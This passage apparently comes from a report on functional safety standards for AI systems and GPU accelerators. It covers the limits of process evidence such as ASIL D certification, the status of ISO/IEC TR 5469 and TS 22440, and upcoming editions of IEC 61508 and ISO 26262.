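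Reviews and proofs can make it plausible that a short monitoring program has no faults, but not that 7 million lines of code have none. Process evidence can therefore help justify a very high level for a monitor. For the GPU platform, an ASIL D certificate is a good reason to expect fewer faults than in ordinary software, but it doesn't establish a failure rate.

### Standards in preparation

The technical report TR 5469, which sorts AI technology into classes, contains no requirements, so a developer can't comply with it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. The voting and comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

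Part 1 covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions, according to the project description in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Developers are meant to use Part 1 with the existing functional safety standards. The description doesn't mention GPUs or other accelerators. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* gives Part 2 a similar scope.

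NVIDIA's inspection laboratory works with the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 and the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, but committees have been preparing a third edition of each. ISO 26262 already has a part with guidance on semiconductors, where rules on accelerators would fit naturally. The Chinese-led project also plans hardware safety requirements, but its national approval was announced only in September 2026. Drafts can still change before publication, so a safety case written now has to rely on the current editions and justify separately how it deals with the GPU.
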